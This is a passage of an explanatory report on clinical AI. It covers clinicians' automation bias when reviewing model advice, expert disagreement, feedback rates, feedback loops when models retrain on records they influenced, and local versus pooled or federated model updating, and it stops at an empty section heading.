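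Showing physicians how reliable a model's advice is can reduce the problem. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the traffic lights relied on other AI models, they might miss errors that all the models share, which is also a weakness of AI judges.

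The format of a model's advice also affects radiologists' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several ways for a model to explain its answer to radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, even though doctors are used to working with such lists.

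Automation bias leads doctors to make fewer corrections, but not necessarily less accurate ones. For a developer who wants to learn from feedback, the main problem is therefore the outputs that nobody corrected. If the developer counts every unchanged draft as a good example, the errors that two thirds of doctors miss will enter the training data as if a doctor had approved them.

### Experts who disagree

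Even careful corrections can conflict. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 sets of patient readings, which covered six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Grades ran from A (relatively stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). The team trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive care database.

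The models often disagreed. Pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.255, with a range from −0.01 to 0.48. Kappa is a measure of agreement on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. One consultant had given an E to 10% of the cases, and the resulting model gave an E to 11.2% of the new records. For another consultant and the resulting model, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. Both models could reproduce their own consultant's grades fairly well, which suggests that each consultant applied a consistent standard and that the standards differed. A hospital that adopted either model would also be adopting one consultant's standard for which patients are very sick.

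Majority voting, the usual way to resolve disagreement, worked poorly. The team treated A as the correct grade for the half of the records in which the patient left intensive care alive within the hour, and E for the half in which the patient died within the hour. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants was correct 25.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the majority grade of only the most consistent consultants. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

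That advice needs some caution. Labelling every patient A would have scored 0.5, so even the better model was useless for this task, and 60 training cases is very few. A model can also learn easily from a doctor who is consistent but inaccurate, such as one who always applies the same simple, wrong rule.

Clinicians can disagree widely even when they apply the same written criteria. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three emergency specialists applied the same checklist to the same 117 records and judged 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6% of the urinary catheters unnecessary. Most of the disagreement came from two of the ten checklist items, and removing one of them narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 30-fold to threefold. A developer whose reviewers disagree should therefore look for the specific question they disagree on before concluding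 that they are careless.

Experts also disagree about AI outputs. *Performance of large language models in urological decision support* reports low agreement (kappa 0.284 to 0.324) between two evaluators who scored language models' answers about kidney stones. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists labelled 50 cases. One matched the reference labels on all 50 and the other on 34. Fifteen of the 16 disagreements concerned whether there was enough information to decide or which treatment was best. The researchers suggest that one oncologist may have followed the study's definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice. If so, the second oncologist's 16 differing answers were not clearly errors.

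### What a panel of three can fix

When a question does have a right answer, more reviewers help, provided that they work independently. Suppose three reviewers are each right 85% of the time on a yes/no question. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

The panel is right about 94% of the time and makes well under half as many errors as a single reviewer. It is still slightly less accurate than the 95% model in the fracture example, which suggests how much checking a good model's disputed answers might need.

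The gain shrinks if all three reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion, because a wrong suggestion can mislead them together. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time when the AI is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 91%. The loss comes from the cases where the AI is wrong and needs correcting. The majority is right 97% of the time when the AI is right, but only 35% of the time when it is wrong. That is worse than a single reviewer's 40%, because voting amplifies whichever answer reviewers are more likely to give.

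Inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. At that accuracy, at least two out of three would be right only about 10% of the time. A developer who sent those mammograms to a panel of three would get nearly every label wrong, even though three radiologists had reviewed each one.

Consultation among language models has a similar effect. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested panels of AI agents on 11,094 medical questions. With one model, Qwen3-32B, consultation before the vote raised the share of unanimous answers from 67.6% to 94.2%. But the share of questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong also rose, from 14.8% to 27.0%, and unanimity became little better than chance as a sign that an answer was right. Doctors may not behave like this, but their agreement, too, is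 good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed.

So adjudicators should record an answer before they see the AI's output or the disputed correction. They should also work without seeing one another's ratings, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend.

### Few clinicians send feedback

Developers also get feedback from only a small share of users, and mostly on a small share of outputs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, where the team tried hard to collect more. The 31 physicians were volunteers who had agreed to rate notes, the rating form took a median of 38 seconds, and the team sent regular reminders. The team asked each physician for about 20 ratings, or about 620 in total, but received 356. Most physicians fell short of the target.

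Response rates vary enormously with how a system asks for feedback:

| System | Form of feedback | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe at UC San Francisco | Optional written comment | 0.93% of visits |
| Celsus Mammography, Moscow | Click to agree or disagree | About 1.4% of examinations |
| Scribe at UC Davis | Short survey, with reminders | 4.7% of notes |
| TREWS sepsis alert | Evaluation as part of handling the alert | 89% of alerts |

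TREWS probably did so well because answering was part of clinicians' jobs. Other systems could also require answers, but clinicians can then enter meaningless ones, like the "CCCC" that clinicians in Saudi Arabia typed to get past a medication alert.

Edits don't avoid the problem, even though doctors make them anyway, because doctors differ greatly in how much they edit. At Davis, the average share of AI-written words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If a developer gave every changed word equal weight, one note from the heaviest editor would count as much as about 36 notes of the same length from the lightest. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits, and the data don't show whether those notes were perfect or nobody had read them.

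An unused draft is just as ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI's draft replies. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so the low rate doesn't show that the professionals rejected most of the drafts as inadequate.

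In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the notes that physicians rated contained an error they thought could cause serious harm if left in. The physicians were enthusiasts rating their own notes, so the estimate may be too high or too low. But a developer relying only on voluntary comments couldn't calculate such a rate, because it wouldn't know how many notes had been checked.

### Is "clinician in the loop" a flawed safeguard?

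Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026) that the policy of having clinicians approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. They say it rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

In their example, an endocrinologist sees a benign cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's view may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor may therefore accept the AI's view despite disagreeing with it. This implies that some of the corrections most valuable for learning will never be recorded.

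HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) presents a *Lancet* viewpoint arguing that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a milder position that oversight can work if clinicians understand the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice.

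There is good evidence that clinicians catch errors. The review *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions. The omitted details may not have mattered much, because when the six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time.

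Experience also seems to protect some specialists from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of the scans normal, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% normal with and without AI. They did better than the veteran radiologists did with mammograms, but their result comes from only 30 readings in each condition.

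Evidence from real care is rarer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few AI-drafted replies and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. This suggests they didn't accept the drafts blindly, but a doctor can edit every message and still leave a wrong dose in. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against copying, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

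The critics are right that clinicians' review is not a reliable failsafe. Even the good result for speech recognition left 7.8%, and the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty messages were the only check before the messages went out. Review is still useful, and it works best when an experienced clinician meets a conspicuous error, such as a report of a splint on an arm that has none. Such a correction is very likely right, and a developer can use it with little checking. Objections to a close diagnostic call deserve much less trust, particularly if the model has the better record on such cases.

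### A study that could settle it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with planted errors, or from audits too small to show how often corrections are right in daily use. A better study would randomly sample the outputs of a tool in routine use, covering every user and including outputs that clinicians accepted. Researchers would then compare both the AI's output and the clinician's final version with the reference standard.

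If about two thirds of corrections were wrong, a sample of about 330 would be enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Accepted outputs would need a much larger sample because errors among them are rarer. In the fracture example, the model and the reviewer agree in 860 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong in only 5 of those, so finding 50 such errors would mean checking about 8,600 accepted outputs. A panel that is right 94% of the time would be too inaccurate for this, because it would wrongly dispute more than 500 of the correct outputs. The study should therefore start with conditions where later evidence, such as a biopsy or another scan, is firmer than opinion, and it should give patients whose output nobody questioned the same follow-up as the rest.

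The researchers should also randomise when clinicians see the AI's answer. Half would record their own judgement first, and half would see it straight away, as they do now. Comparing the groups would show how many sound objections clinicians fail to raise because of automation bias, and whether the objections they do raise are better than the ones they would have made alone.

For a yes/no output, how a developer should use corrections depends on the share that are right. If that share is well above half, the developer can justify training on corrections in bulk, after filtering out the ones that depend on information the model never had. If it is nearer the 32% of the fracture example, the developer should use corrections only to choose which cases the experts look at next.

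## What happens when a model learns from records it has influenced?

When clinicians act on a model's output, the output changes what happens to patients or what staff write about them, and the resulting records may then train the next version of the model. This feedback loop can make the retrained model worse even if the developer has checked every correction and every record is honest and accurate. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk learning systems to guard against such loops.

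A model can influence the records it later learns from in several ways. Its prediction may prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. A prediction may also bring about its own outcome, as when doctors withdraw care from a patient with a poor predicted chance of survival. Or a clinician may copy the model's suggestion into the record, where it is later used as the correct answer in training.

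### When the alert works

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without early treatment. It correctly puts their risk at 30%, and the hospital's alert threshold is 20%. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating these patients early, and only 150 deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, so the new version puts the risk for similar patients at 15%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, and the next year 300 patients deteriorate.

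If the hospital retrains every year on the latest year's records alone, the model swings back and forth:

| Year | Alerts for these patients | Patients who deteriorate | Risk the next version learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 150 | 15% |
| 2 | No | 300 | 30% |
| 3 | Yes | 150 | 15% |
| 4 | No | 300 | 30% |

On average, 225 patients a year deteriorate, compared with 150 if the hospital had kept the original model. Keeping older records in the training data delays the problem. A version trained on 1,000 such patients from before the alerts began and 1,000 from after would estimate the risk at 22.5%, and the alerts would continue. The estimate falls to the threshold once there are twice as many later patients as earlier ones.

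These records are accurate, and 15% is a correct estimate of the risk for patients who get an alert. But to decide who needs an alert, the hospital has to know the risk without one. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the error to the extra causal path that a score creates when it prompts treatment. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins. If the statins work, a version retrained on these patients will underestimate the risk for similar people who haven't taken them.

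Treatment can distort records even before anyone uses a model. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) cites a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The usual explanation is that hospitals already treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. The paper warns that a model that keeps learning could pick up an error like this after release, when nobody is looking for it.

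Recalibration has the same weakness as retraining. A hospital may see half as many events as its model predicted because the alerts work. Routine monitoring can mislead in the same way. UC San Diego would retrain its sepsis model, COMPOSER, if the share of correct alerts fell too low. But if early antibiotics keep a patient's organ-failure score from worsening, the patient does not meet the team's study definition of sepsis, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

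### When the prediction causes the outcome

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that a model could predict a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, leading doctors to offer them palliative instead of curative treatment. The patients' deaths would then reinforce the prediction.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one don't get ECMO, and they die. The next version of the model, trained on records of these deaths, puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO meanwhile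 improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when a model can harm patients without any loss of measured performance. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit, even though the model would look very accurate.

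Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups by a feature that doctors used to ignore. Before the model was introduced, either everyone got the treatment or nobody did. Now only one group gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve the treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The model is harmful if the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it. Both conclusions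 hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's risk estimates match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model did not change any treatment that affected outcomes. So a useful model should become less well calibrated, as the alert in the worked example did when the risk fell from 30% to 15%. Real treatment policies are messier than those in the proof, but the team found harmful cases in numerical tests without assuming extreme treatment effects.

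### When the label copies the model

When clinicians accept wrong suggestions, the records overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 X-rays and radiologists catch a third of the errors, about the same share of faulty message drafts that doctors caught in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. If the radiologists never change a correct answer, the records will show only 17 errors. A model that is 95% accurate will seem to be 98.3% accurate, and the other 33 errors will enter the next training set as confirmed examples.

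Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, points out that an accepted suggestion looks the same in the record as an entry the doctor made unaided. The suggestion may also be based on a label that was already doubtful. In one of Stummer's examples, a German family doctor records borderline high blood pressure under the code for definite hypertension, partly because billing requires a code. A model trained on many such records might suggest that code for other borderline patients, and each time a doctor accepted it, the next version would have one more example to learn from.

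Automation bias makes clinicians more likely to copy a model's output into the record. Copied labels and self-fulfilling predictions are hard to spot because they make a bad model look good. When treatment prevents an outcome that the model predicted, the model looks worse than it is, and somebody will probably investigate.

### What the simulations found

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated a feedback loop using about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They trained models to predict death and updated them year by year. In the basic simulation, whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the recorded outcome to death, as if doctors had given up on the patient.

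Without these changes, a model that the team updated every year did better than one trained only on the first two years, but with them it did worse. In another test, the false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but more and more survivors crossed the threshold and became false positives. The rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement.

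These assumptions are extreme. About 10% of the patients died, so a group of 1,000 would include 900 survivors. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the model would wrongly flag 180 of them, and the simulation would record 280 deaths instead of 100. A hospital would surely notice if its deaths nearly tripled. The simulation more plausibly describes copied labels, because a wrong diagnosis can enter the record without anyone dying.

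In a second study of the same records, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for design choices that would slow the damage. They again assumed the worst case in most tests, with every false alarm becoming a label. Several choices made a difference:

- **The threshold.** The setting with the best initial balance between missed cases and false alarms had a false-positive rate of 19%. A setting with a rate of 9% was slightly worse at first but gave better results on average after 2002.
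- **The size of the model.** A large neural network did better than a simple model on clean data, but it deteriorated much faster when its own errors entered the labels.
- **Old data.** If the team kept all the earlier records, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones. If it discarded old records, frequent updates were significantly worse.
- **Corrections.** Keeping a random half of the false alarms out of the labels worked better than halving the false-positive rate by moving the threshold.

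The last result supports collecting clinicians' corrections, as long as clinicians catch errors of every kind. A threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas correcting a random half of the errors fixes some that the model was most confident about. Software was a poor substitute for clinicians here, as none of three automatic methods found the corrupted labels better than chance in a set of credit records that the team also tested.

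In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated clinicians acting on models' predictions and preventing some of the predicted outcomes. They used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatments worked. To compare models, they set each one to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged.

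| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrained a mortality model once after using it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Built a mortality model after introducing one for acute kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Introduced both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The results with two models show that a developer can't avoid the problem by only excluding patients its own model has affected. If a kidney alert saves lives, patients with the same blood results are less likely to die than before, which changes the data for every mortality model at the hospital.

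Retraining can still be valuable when a model's predictions haven't influenced the records it learns from. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. Trained on records from 2016 and 2017, the model had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. This was a simulation on past records, so the predictions couldn't have affected anyone's care.

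All these studies show what could happen under assumptions the researchers chose. Vaid's team notes that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how well the resulting treatment will work. The range from 9% to 39% reflects that uncertainty. The simulations also can't show how often staff would notice a loop and stop it.

### Has it happened in a hospital?

Nobody seems to have documented a clinical system that got worse because it was retrained on records it had influenced. Adam and colleagues take the real case they cite from the property market, where an analysis found that Zillow's automated valuations amplified pricing errors. Epic's first sepsis model learned from clinicians' behaviour, but that behaviour came before the model's alerts.

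This question is already a practical one for some clinical systems. When researchers built the fourth version of Scotland's national score for the risk of emergency admission, using the records of about 4.8 million residents, earlier versions were already in use. Doctors may therefore have acted on earlier scores for some of the patients in the new training data. The paper on the fourth version, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, discusses how to update such a score safely.

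*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) compares a model's predicted readmissions with actual readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year of that period, readmissions may have started to fall below the predicted number. This could mean that care had improved or that the model was losing its calibration. The hospital used the score to measure quality, so this isn't clear evidence that the model affected the outcomes it predicted, but the same doubt would arise if the score were used to trigger alerts.

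The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that feedback loops are rare. Most clinical models are locked, so few have had the chance to learn from records they influenced. If a model did learn from labels copied from its own output, its measured accuracy would probably improve, so nobody would have much reason to investigate.

### Recording what clinicians saw

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. Stummer proposes doing this with software that would tag each record entry containing a model's suggestion with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. If more than 15% of the records in a planned training set had tags, automatic retraining would pause while someone investigated.

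Stummer knows of no hospital that uses such a system, and offers 15% only as a starting point. No single percentage is likely to work. A scribe that drafts every note would exceed the limit immediately. An alert that affects 1,000 patients out of 20,000 would stay at 5%, even if those 1,000 included nearly everyone at high risk. Measuring the share separately for each risk group and each diagnosis would be better.

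Tagging also requires access to the hospital's record software, which may not supply the necessary details, and clinicians may see tagging as surveillance of their judgement. It still seems worthwhile, because without tags nobody can tell which records a model has influenced.

But tags can't show what would have happened without the model. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that flagged patients whom doctors didn't treat are no substitute for patients without a score. Doctors often leave a patient untreated because the patient looks well, so the untreated group tends to be healthier.

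Developers could leave every flagged patient out of the update. This crude rule was among the most effective remedies in both of Adam's studies, but the model then learns little from new high-risk patients, the ones it most needs to recognise.

### Asking for a judgement first

Clinicians can't copy the model's output if they record their opinion before seeing it. Adam and colleagues suggest asking for this opinion in a small random sample of patients, then asking again straight after the prediction appears, to measure how much it changed the clinician's opinion. Developers could then exclude from the training data the kinds of cases in which the model had a strong influence.

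The main drawback of having experts label cases without the model's output is the time it takes. Three experts who each spend two minutes per image on 1,000 images will need 100 hours in total. At the bedside, asking clinicians for their opinion before showing them the model's also delays a warning that may be urgent, so hospitals may prefer to have a panel label stored cases later. The panel's labels are more useful for images than for outcomes. Experts who have never seen the model's output would still find that 150 of the 1,000 flagged patients deteriorated, and a model trained on their labels would still learn a risk of 15%.

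### Withholding the output from a random group

The most direct way to learn what happens without alerts is to switch some off. A hospital can choose a random group of patients, hide their scores from clinicians and train the next version only on that group. These patients can still have all the usual treatments, but the score doesn't influence who gets them. Penda Health similarly hid its tool's alerts from half of its clinicians, but did so to evaluate the tool.

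Suppose the hospital in the worked example hides the alert for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients. About 30 of them will deteriorate instead of 15, but the hospital will learn that the risk without an alert is probably between 21% and 40%, which is just precise enough to justify keeping the alerts. If it retrained the model without hiding any alerts, the alerts would stop and 150 more patients would deteriorate the following year. However, retraining a whole model would require hiding alerts for far more than 100 patients, which would cause more harm.

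Those 15 patients are the ethical problem. A doctor who has an accurate score available would normally have a duty to consider it. Chislett and colleagues compare several ways of choosing who goes without:

| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without individual consent | The group represents all patients | Patients lose useful information without having agreed to it |
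| Random hospitals or areas | Doctors treat all their own patients alike | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the areas may not be typical |
| Volunteers | Patients decide for themselves | Volunteers differ from other patients, and there may be too few |

Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out groups are generally necessary for updating models that affect care. They lean towards random selection, because a biased group produces a worse model for everyone. But they say that if going without the score could seriously harm a patient, even the patient's consent may not justify withholding it. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* finds hold-out groups easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, which aren't life-threatening and which dentists usually find without the score.

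By that standard, hiding working sepsis alerts would be very hard to defend. A hospital could avoid most of the difficulty when it first introduces a tool. If it can't start on every ward at once, it can choose the order at random and use the waiting wards as the comparison group. Nobody loses an alert they would otherwise have had, although the comparison ends when the last ward joins. The ethical objection also assumes that the score helps. If a score leads clinicians to withhold ECMO from transplant patients, patients without a score may do better.

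A random comparison also shows whether the model improves patients' health. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree in principle but warn that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

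### Modelling the treatment

Causal modelling is meant to provide the same information without withholding anything. The model estimates a patient's risk both with and without a given treatment. In the worked example, it would report 15% with early treatment and 30% without, and the hospital would base its alerts on the second number. One method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, to make the treated and untreated groups comparable.

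This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, and nobody records how patients look, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. Chislett and colleagues add that many hospitals, particularly in the UK, can't record which interventions a score prompted, and that doctors often couldn't say how much the score influenced them. Data from randomised trials would avoid much of this problem, but few hospitals have enough.

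Causal modelling also has less to learn from when clinicians follow the model closely, and better records can't fix this. If doctors treat every patient who triggers an alert, there are no untreated patients to compare them with. A hospital that relies on causal modelling should therefore still withhold the model's output for a small random group of patients where the risk is low enough, and check the causal estimates against those patients' outcomes.

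## Are local or pooled updates safer, and can anyone tell?

A hospital that has kept its model's influence out of the training records must still decide whose records to use. Some of the best evidence for using the hospital's own records comes from PERISCOPE, a commercial system that estimates a patient's risk of infection after surgery.

Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, trained the model on 46,770 operations at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. They tested it at Radboud, another Dutch academic hospital, and at a non-academic hospital in Genk, Belgium. They then retrained it separately on each of those hospitals' records up to 2021, and compared the versions on operations from 2022 and 2023. These are the results for infections within 30 days:

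| Hospital | Infection rate | AUC, Leiden model | AUC, local model | Calibration slope, Leiden model | Calibration slope, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden | 14% | 0.82 | (same model) | 0.90 | (same model) |
| Radboud | 15% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Genk | 4% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

The calibration slope is the value of b that recalibration would need, so 1 is ideal. At Genk, the Leiden model's estimates were much too close together and generally too high. Recalibration could have fixed both problems but couldn't have raised the AUC, so retraining clearly did more than recalibration could have.

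No model in the study was trained on all three hospitals' records, so the results show that a local model can beat one imported from elsewhere, not that it can beat a pooled one. Both hospitals also had plenty of data for retraining (58,575 and 69,410 operations). Several of the authors work for the vendor or own shares in it. The team counted a patient as infected if staff had registered an infection, operated to treat one, or given antibiotics for more than 72 hours, so some of the improvement may have come from learning each hospital's prescribing habits.

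### Training on many hospitals' records

*Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared each hospital's own model with a pooled model and a federated one. The models predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, and the training data covered 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals. In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records. Usually each hospital trains on its own patients and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them.

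The local models had an AUC of 0.770 on later operations, compared with 0.826 for the federated model and 0.856 for the pooled model. None of the 23 hospitals did best with its own model. Five had too few cases to train one, but the pooled model's AUC was above 0.80 at four of them. The largest hospitals gained little from the others' data. About half of the total improvement came from the first four hospitals in the network.

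The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with PERISCOPE. The hospitals in Cao's study had about 1,900 training cases each on average, whereas Radboud and Genk had tens of thousands. Cao's hospitals were also similar to one another. All of them performed heart surgery, and academic hospitals supplied 98% of the cases. The pooled model was well calibrated overall, but Cao and colleagues didn't check calibration at each hospital, and they acknowledge that some hospitals may need to recalibrate the model.

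Two smaller comparisons give less support to pooling. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* covers two University of Florida centres, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* used five intensive care databases to predict which patients could come off a ventilator. The table gives AUCs:

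| Prediction | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, 23 hospitals | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.856 |
| Long intensive care stay, Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Long intensive care stay, Jacksonville | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Coming off a ventilator, five databases | 0.77 on average (0.68 to 0.84) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

In Florida, local models did as well as the pooled model on data from their own centres. They did much worse when the centres swapped models, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79. PERISCOPE showed the same pattern. In the ventilator study, the federated model did slightly worse than the average local one.

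Training alone reduces accuracy most at hospitals with little data. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* tested models that measure angles on images of the spine. At one hospital with few images, the local model's average error was 16.5 degrees, compared with 7.0 for the pooled model. At two hospitals with more images, the local models were at least as accurate as the pooled one. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 122,251 intensive care stays across three health systems. Pooling improved only modestly on models trained on all of a system's own data, and its advantage shrank as local data accumulated.

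The wider literature mostly favours training across sites over training locally. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 articles published up to March 2024. Federated and similar methods had higher accuracy than local training in 83% of comparisons. Pooling had higher accuracy than these methods in 78% of comparisons, but about the same AUC. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, a German study of tissue images, the federated model did slightly better than the pooled one.

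### When tuning for one hospital harms another

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Training on data from all seven improved predictions for both types of hospital. But when they fine-tuned the model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at the academic ones. If a vendor released that version to every hospital, the improvement at community hospitals would come with worse predictions for patients at academic ones.

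Grouping hospitals by type didn't fully solve this. Fine-tuning on data from the same type of hospital helped at six of the seven hospitals. At the seventh, the best model was trained without data from one other academic hospital. Those two hospitals differed greatly in how many of their patients were in a diagnostic group made up mainly of palliative care patients, for whom the model worked worst. Grouping patients may work better than grouping hospitals. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) describes an earlier study of 50 hospitals in which training a separate model for each cluster of similar patients beat ordinary federated training.

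On this evidence, a small hospital should start from a pooled or federated model and recalibrate it. A large hospital with unusual patients may do better by retraining, but it should compare its retrained model with both a pooled model and its current one. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons of accuracy on past records, with recorded outcomes or expert labels as the right answers. It doesn't show how well either approach would work with clinicians' corrections, or whether patients would be better off.

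### How long would a bad update go unnoticed?

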